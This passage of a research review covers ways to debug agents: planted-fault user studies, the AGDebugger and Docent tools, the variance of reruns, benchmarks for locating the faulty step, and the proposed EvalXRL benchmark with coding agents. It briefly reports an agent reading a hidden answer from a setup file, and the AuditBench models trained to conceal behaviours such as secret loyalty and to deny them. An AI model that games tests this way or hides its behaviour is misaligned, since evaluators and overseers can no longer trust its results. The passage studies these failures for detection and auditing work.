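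Later evidence on people repairing agents is limited. The 2026 robot study by Merker and colleagues measured improvements in a learned reward, not in the behaviour of a retrained robot. Rachum and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Paleja and colleagues as the closest one to measure how well people completed a task, but that study used a hand-designed agent that had not learned a policy.

### Causal content, practitioners and planted faults

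These studies used explanations with very different causal content, and most tested people who do not develop agents for a living.

| Study | Causal content of the explanation | Participants | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Generated picture of a state with a different action | People without machine learning expertise | Hidden part of the screen |
| Sequeira and Gervasio | None, only selected clips | Online participants | Altered vision and reward |
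| Amitai and colleagues | None, only clips selected by query or importance | Graduate students with some AI training | Programmed switch between policies |
| *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* | The agent's predictions of what its actions would lead to | AI experts and developers | Flaws in the agent's own model |
| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi | Effects of other actions and changes that would alter the choice, mixed with associations | People without reinforcement learning expertise | Faults from training, exposed by a designed level |

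Planted faults are useful because the researchers know the right answer and can give every participant the same problem. But researchers can also easily choose a fault that suits the explanation they are testing. For example, a hidden ship suits pictures in which the ship never moves, and a trigger made of two menu options suits a query tool. The tests would be more informative if someone other than each tool's developers chose the faults.

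None of these studies measures whether causal explanations help people repair a learned policy better than non-causal ones do. Rachum and colleagues (2026) also say that none of the earlier studies they review directly compares explanation methods on a controlled set of faults. The Space Invaders and ASQ-IT studies each compare two methods, but only on one or two planted faults and without asking people to repair the agent.

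A fair comparison would have to separate the benefit of intervening from other advantages. Suppose practitioners must repair the treasure-grid agents that were trained with a low discount factor or clipped rewards. One group can move a treasure and rerun the policy, while another can only watch five fixed clips. The first group may do better just because its members can choose what to look at. The second group should therefore be able to search a large library of recordings, and both groups should have the same time limit and training. Adding a third group with only the code, training logs and ordinary replays would show whether either tool helps.

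Rachum and colleagues warn that when people are asked to repair an agent, the results depend on both the quality of the explanation and their skill at implementing a solution. Someone might correctly identify the low discount factor but make a mistake while retraining the agent. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving all participants the same list of settings to choose from and having software retrain the agent. They could then record the diagnosis and test the repaired policy in new layouts, so that a change that only hides the fault in one layout would not count as a repair.

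## Language models as the agent being debugged and as the debugger

At each step of a task, a language-model agent reads the text so far, writes a message or a command for a tool such as a web browser, and receives the result as more text. The text so far is the state, and the message or command is the action. Developers now train many of the underlying models by reinforcement learning, but someone debugging an agent often can't retrain the model and has to change its instructions, tools or environment instead.

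Some experiments are easier on language model agents than on a game-playing network. The practitioner can force a different action by typing a different message, or edit the state by changing what a tool returned. Knowing where to intervene is difficult because a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*.

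### Editing a message and continuing from there

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) present AGDebugger, a tool for teams of language-model agents that send each other messages. They first interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who typically saved all the messages to one text file and read it after the run. To test a change, the developers had to restart the whole task, and the original error might not occur again.

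AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message. When the user edits an earlier message, the software restores the saved states and lets the agents continue from the edited version. The new conversation appears in a separate column beside the old one, so the user can see where they diverge. The restored state is only approximate. For an agent that browses the web, the software records the page address and scroll position but not the scripts running on the page. The software also can't undo an email that an agent has already sent.

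The researchers tested the tool on Magentic-One, a team in which one agent plans and four others browse the web, read files, write code and run it. One task was to find how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 batted that season. The agents exchanged 71 messages and gave a wrong answer.

Six people looked for the errors in two failed runs, using AGDebugger for one and a version without resets or the overview for the other. Five preferred the full tool, but the descriptions of the errors were equally good with both. On average, participants read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before making an edit.

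Eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer. They rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, but only two succeeded. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified one, and five changed the plan. Both successful participants had edited an early message. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit may have less effect because the model still reads the earlier messages, which conflict with it.

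This part of the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people would have succeeded without the resets. It also didn't test whether users could repair the agents, since editing a message changes one run but not the agents. AGDebugger also lets users change an agent's standing instructions, but nobody did, apparently for fear of breaking something they didn't understand. A practitioner who finds that "sort the table first" fixes one run still has to add it to the agent's instructions and test it on other questions.

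### Docent and the missing software packages

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the research organisation Transluce that reduces how much of the agents' transcripts a user has to read. A language model summarises the transcripts, searches them for behaviour that the user describes in ordinary words, and groups the results. The user can then change a message or tool result and restart an agent from a snapshot of its virtual machine.

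Their main example is InterCode, a set of computer security puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 68.6% of 79 puzzles over five runs each. When the researchers used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck, they noticed that many of the tools it tried to use were missing. They fixed this fault in the environment by installing the missing packages and enabling network access. They then ran every puzzle again to confirm the repair, and the success rate rose to 78%.

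After this change, the agent still failed all five attempts at 11 puzzles. Four of these were broken, for example because the official answer was out of date. The agent solved five of the other seven after the researchers gave it a hint or edited its code. These interventions help show how close the agent was to succeeding, but some hints contained much of the solution, so the successes don't show that a general change to the agent would have helped.

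In another set of puzzles, Docent's search found a run in which the agent had read the answer from a setup file that should have been hidden. The researchers removed the answer from the tool's output, and the agent then failed all ten runs. How much this proves depends on how often the agent succeeded with the answer in view. If it had succeeded in only one run out of five, ten failures in a row would happen about 11% of the time even if removing the answer had no effect.

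Meng and colleagues say that Docent's summaries often contain false positives, and they didn't test whether Docent helps people find faults faster. The index of Transluce's *Docent* documentation now lists pages on search, grouping and automated judging, but none on editing and rerunning an agent. Transluce says some users monitor runs during reinforcement learning for unwanted behaviour, which could reveal a fault before training ends.

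### Why one successful rerun proves little

Because language models usually generate text partly at random, the same agent can fail a task and then complete it without any change. If a practitioner edits a message and the agent succeeds when rerun, the original message may have caused the failure, or the agent may have succeeded by chance.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often luck affects whether agents fail. They ran three teams of agents on 200 web tasks each and collected 536 failures. When they restarted a failed task from the beginning, the same failure occurred 68% of the time, and it occurred in all three reruns in only 41% of cases. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. All of these runs used a temperature of 0, the setting that is supposed to make a model always pick its most probable next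 word.

Luan and colleagues' software, SymTrace, removes some of this variation. It records every response from the model and the tools, feeds the recorded responses back in until it reaches the step the user wants to change, and then lets the agents act freely. This raised the share of reruns with the same failure to 81%. The steps after the agents start acting freely can still vary. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay.

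A practitioner therefore needs repeated runs with and without the edit, starting from the same point. Suppose the agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs without the edit and 8 of 10 with it. If the edit had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. With the same success rates over twice as many runs (6 of 20 and 16 of 20), the probability falls to about 0.4%.

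Luck averages out over hundreds of failures, so researchers can compare methods even if each one gets few attempts. Luan and colleagues compared six ways to repair the 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the task with no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Restart after the agents reflect on their failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Restart with advice from a separate critic | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
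| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with advice on the symptom | 1 | 20.2% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than trying again. Even with only one attempt, intervening at a suspicious step was about three times as effective as the best full restart. The successful method differs from the random one in both where it intervenes and what it tells the agent, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

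An accepted answer can also hide an unrepaired fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agents couldn't get the weather records from the web page. In one rerun they correctly answered 30%, but said they had relied on general historical patterns. The evaluator counted this as a success, even though the agents still couldn't read the page.

*DoVer* (2025) and similar systems automate the whole experiment. *DoVer* turns a guess about the faulty step into an edited message, reruns the agents, and compares both the final result and how far the agents got. Measuring progress helps because an edit may correct one mistake and leave another that still prevents success.

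### How accurately software can find the faulty step

Choosing where to intervene requires finding the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this step as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures that three experts labelled by reading the transcripts. Labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

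The best automated method in 2025 found the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the best result for finding the exact step was only 14.2%. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with newer models and a more elaborate method. The method builds a graph of which steps used information from which earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, and traces each error's source and effects.

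In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent omitted a film when comparing two rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The software identified step 16 as the mistake by following the links and checking the table against the comparison.

The table compares DeFA with simply asking the same language model, GLM-5.2, to read the whole transcript and name the faulty step. Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark whose errors are inserted deliberately.

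| | Who&When: plain request | Who&When: DeFA | Who&When Pro: plain request | Who&When Pro: DeFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.4% | 85.4% |
| Exact step | 17.9% | 52.7% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| Within three steps | 68.5% | 71.7% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

On the original benchmark, DeFA finds the exact step nearly three times as often as the plain request, but its advantage almost disappears if answers up to three steps away count as correct. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the plain request did slightly better by that looser measure. DeFA would therefore help a lot with software that edits one step automatically, but would add little for a person who is going to read the neighbouring messages anyway.

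The higher scores on Who&When Pro may partly reflect how its creators inserted the errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, which uses an agent for text games, no reasoning appears after the faulty step, so choosing the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Scores on natural failures can be much lower. *ReCast* (2026) reports 45% accuracy in identifying the exact step on Who&When's automatically generated teams but 33% on Magentic-One, the team that AGDebugger's users worked with.

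Even a perfect score would mean only that the software agreed with the experts. The definition concerns what would have happened after a correction, but the experts judged this only by reading. The definition also assumes that the agent does the later steps correctly, whereas a real agent could make a new mistake. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls in its title for actually running the corrected version. Deng and colleagues provide some practical evidence by feeding their diagnoses to a system that writes reusable instructions for agents. This raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with the usual version of the system.

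### A coding agent as the debugger

A language model can also take the practitioner's place. Rachum and colleagues propose using a coding agent to compare explanation methods. The agent can read and edit files, run programs and retrain a policy. Human studies are slow and expensive, and those on finding faults have each tested only a few faults. With a coding agent, the same comparison could cover many faults and methods.

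A trial in their benchmark, EvalXRL, would go as follows:

1. The researchers plant a fault in a policy's training code or environment.
2. The coding agent receives the code, the faulty policy and a folder of papers, examples and software for one explanation method.
3. It uses the method as often as it likes within a budget, and can change the settings to test each new hypothesis.
4. It repairs the policy, and a separate copy of the environment that it can't reach measures the result.

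The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair recovers:

score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

P_post is the policy's performance after the repair, P_broken is its performance with the fault, and P_clean is the performance of a policy that never had the fault. The software sets negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

Suppose the broken policy earns 20 points and the clean one earns 100. If the coding agent uses an explanation method and repairs the policy to 70, it recovers 50 of the 80 lost points, for a score of 0.625. If it reaches 60 without any method, it scores 40/80, or 0.5. Subtracting the second score from the first shows that the method adds 0.125. Without this subtraction, the method would get credit for the coding agent's own skill.

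Rachum and colleagues also plan trials in which the coding agent receives a plain description of the fault. They expect it to score less than perfectly even then, because it may know what is wrong and still fail to fix it. The shortfall would indicate how much of the difficulty lies in engineering rather than diagnosis.

The EvalXRL paper presents a design without results and leaves the pilot to a follow-up. Rachum and colleagues intend to use the pilot to set the number of trials, which is important because the effects may be small compared with the variation between trials. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, then with six trials per condition, the minimum they propose, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of 0.17. That is larger than the effect of 0.125 in the example. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would require about 90 trials per condition.

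Another risk is that the coding agent may not need an explanation. It can read the training code, where a discount factor of 0.3 would look odd because 0.99 is typical. If it scores 0.95 without an explanation method, no method can add more than 0.05. The cooling agent that learned in summer and works in winter may be a better test, because its code contains no error. Rachum and colleagues also worry that language models have memorised common faults, and plan to include new combinations of faults.

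### How a true explanation could make a repair worse

Rachum and colleagues predict that for at least one fault, a coding agent will do significantly worse with an explanation method than without one. They expect this to happen when a method accurately reports something that isn't the cause.

For example, a saliency map of the cooling agent's policy might correctly show that it relies heavily on the outdoor temperature. The coding agent might conclude that it relies on the temperature too heavily, remove that input and retrain. But a good policy needs that input, so the retrained policy could perform worse in every season. Without the map, the coding agent might have compared the training weather with the current weather and added winter data.

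The clipped score would hide this kind of damage. If the repair reduced the example policy's performance from 20 to 10, the formula would give −0.125, but the benchmark would record 0, the same score as a repair that did nothing. The researchers will therefore use the unclipped score to test this prediction.

They also plan to correct for the number of comparisons, because with nine faults and four methods, about two of the 36 combinations would appear harmful by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

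### What earlier tests with planted faults suggest

Researchers have used planted faults for longer to test explanations of ordinary predictive models. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2020) sorts such faults by whether they are in the training data, the model or the test-time inputs. In some settings, a model's explanations for unfamiliar inputs looked much like those from a model trained on such inputs. A person who looked only at the explanations could therefore miss that the model was working outside its training data. The cooling agent in winter has this kind of fault, so a normal-looking explanation would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

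Two benchmarks from 2026 test tools on language models with planted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country, and to not admit it when asked. An investigating agent then tried to uncover the behaviour with different sets of tools. The most effective tools examined the suspect model's behaviour from outside, using other language models to generate varied prompts for it. According to Rachum and colleagues, tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the investigating agent.

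*Pando* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler faults whose correct explanations are known exactly. It trains a language model to make a yes-or-no decision from ten named pieces of information, following a hidden decision tree. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), which reuses the procedure, one language model sees ten of the decisions and the output of an interpretability tool, then proposes a rule that would explain the decisions. Another model uses that rule to predict the decisions in 90 new cases, and the tool's score is the share of predictions that are correct.

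Rachum and colleagues report that most tools for inspecting the network's internals did no better in *Pando* than prompting the model with the same budget. They cite a similar result from an older benchmark, in which no explanation method beat having no explanation. In a study of program repair, giving language models full records of a program's execution helped in only two of six combinations of data and model.

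These results are good reasons to include trials without a method, but they offer limited support for the prediction of harm, because they mostly show that tools fail to help, not that they make things worse. They also concern finding a behaviour, predicting decisions or repairing ordinary programs. None involves repairing a policy in a control task, where a practitioner can't ask the policy what it is doing.

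### Do results from coding agents apply to people?

Rachum and colleagues call EvalXRL a filter, not a substitute for human studies. A language model reads structured text differently from how a person reads a chart, so a method that helps one may not help the other. Rachum and colleagues cite one study in which language models reached the same conclusions as people about explanations, and another in which researchers warn that the models don't always reproduce the range of human behaviour.

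They think failure would be more informative than success. They see a coding agent as a fairly literal reader, so a method that doesn't help it is unlikely to help a person. I doubt this. A coding agent can run hundreds of experiments, so it may gain nothing from an explanation that would save a person an afternoon. Methods that produce video could also do badly because the agent can't watch it well, even though video was the most useful explanation in the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues. Using coding agents to filter methods might discard some that would help people.

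To check how well the results carry over to people, the researchers suggest interviewing about 12 people with software engineering experience and comparing their verdicts on each method and fault with the coding agent's. They would measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the people and the coding agent each judged half the cases helpful, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so agreement in 75% of cases would give a kappa of 0.5.

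Twelve people can reveal serious misunderstandings but can't measure agreement precisely. If each person judged one case and nine agreed with the coding agent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 43% and 95%. Having each person judge several cases would narrow this range, though one person's answers are likely to resemble each other.

For the check, Rachum and colleagues would use measures such as predicting the agent's next action rather than asking people to repair a policy, because repair also depends on programming skill. But people can predict an agent's next action without understanding its goal. So close agreement on prediction wouldn't show whether a method that helps a coding agent repair a policy would also help a person repair one.

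The results could still be useful to teams that already leave debugging to coding agents. For those teams, the coding agent is the actual user of the explanation, and its repair score measures what they care about. But the score wouldn't measure whether anyone on the team understands the fault afterwards. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method might improve repairs by bypassing understanding, which would leave the team dependent on the coding agent when the next fault appears.
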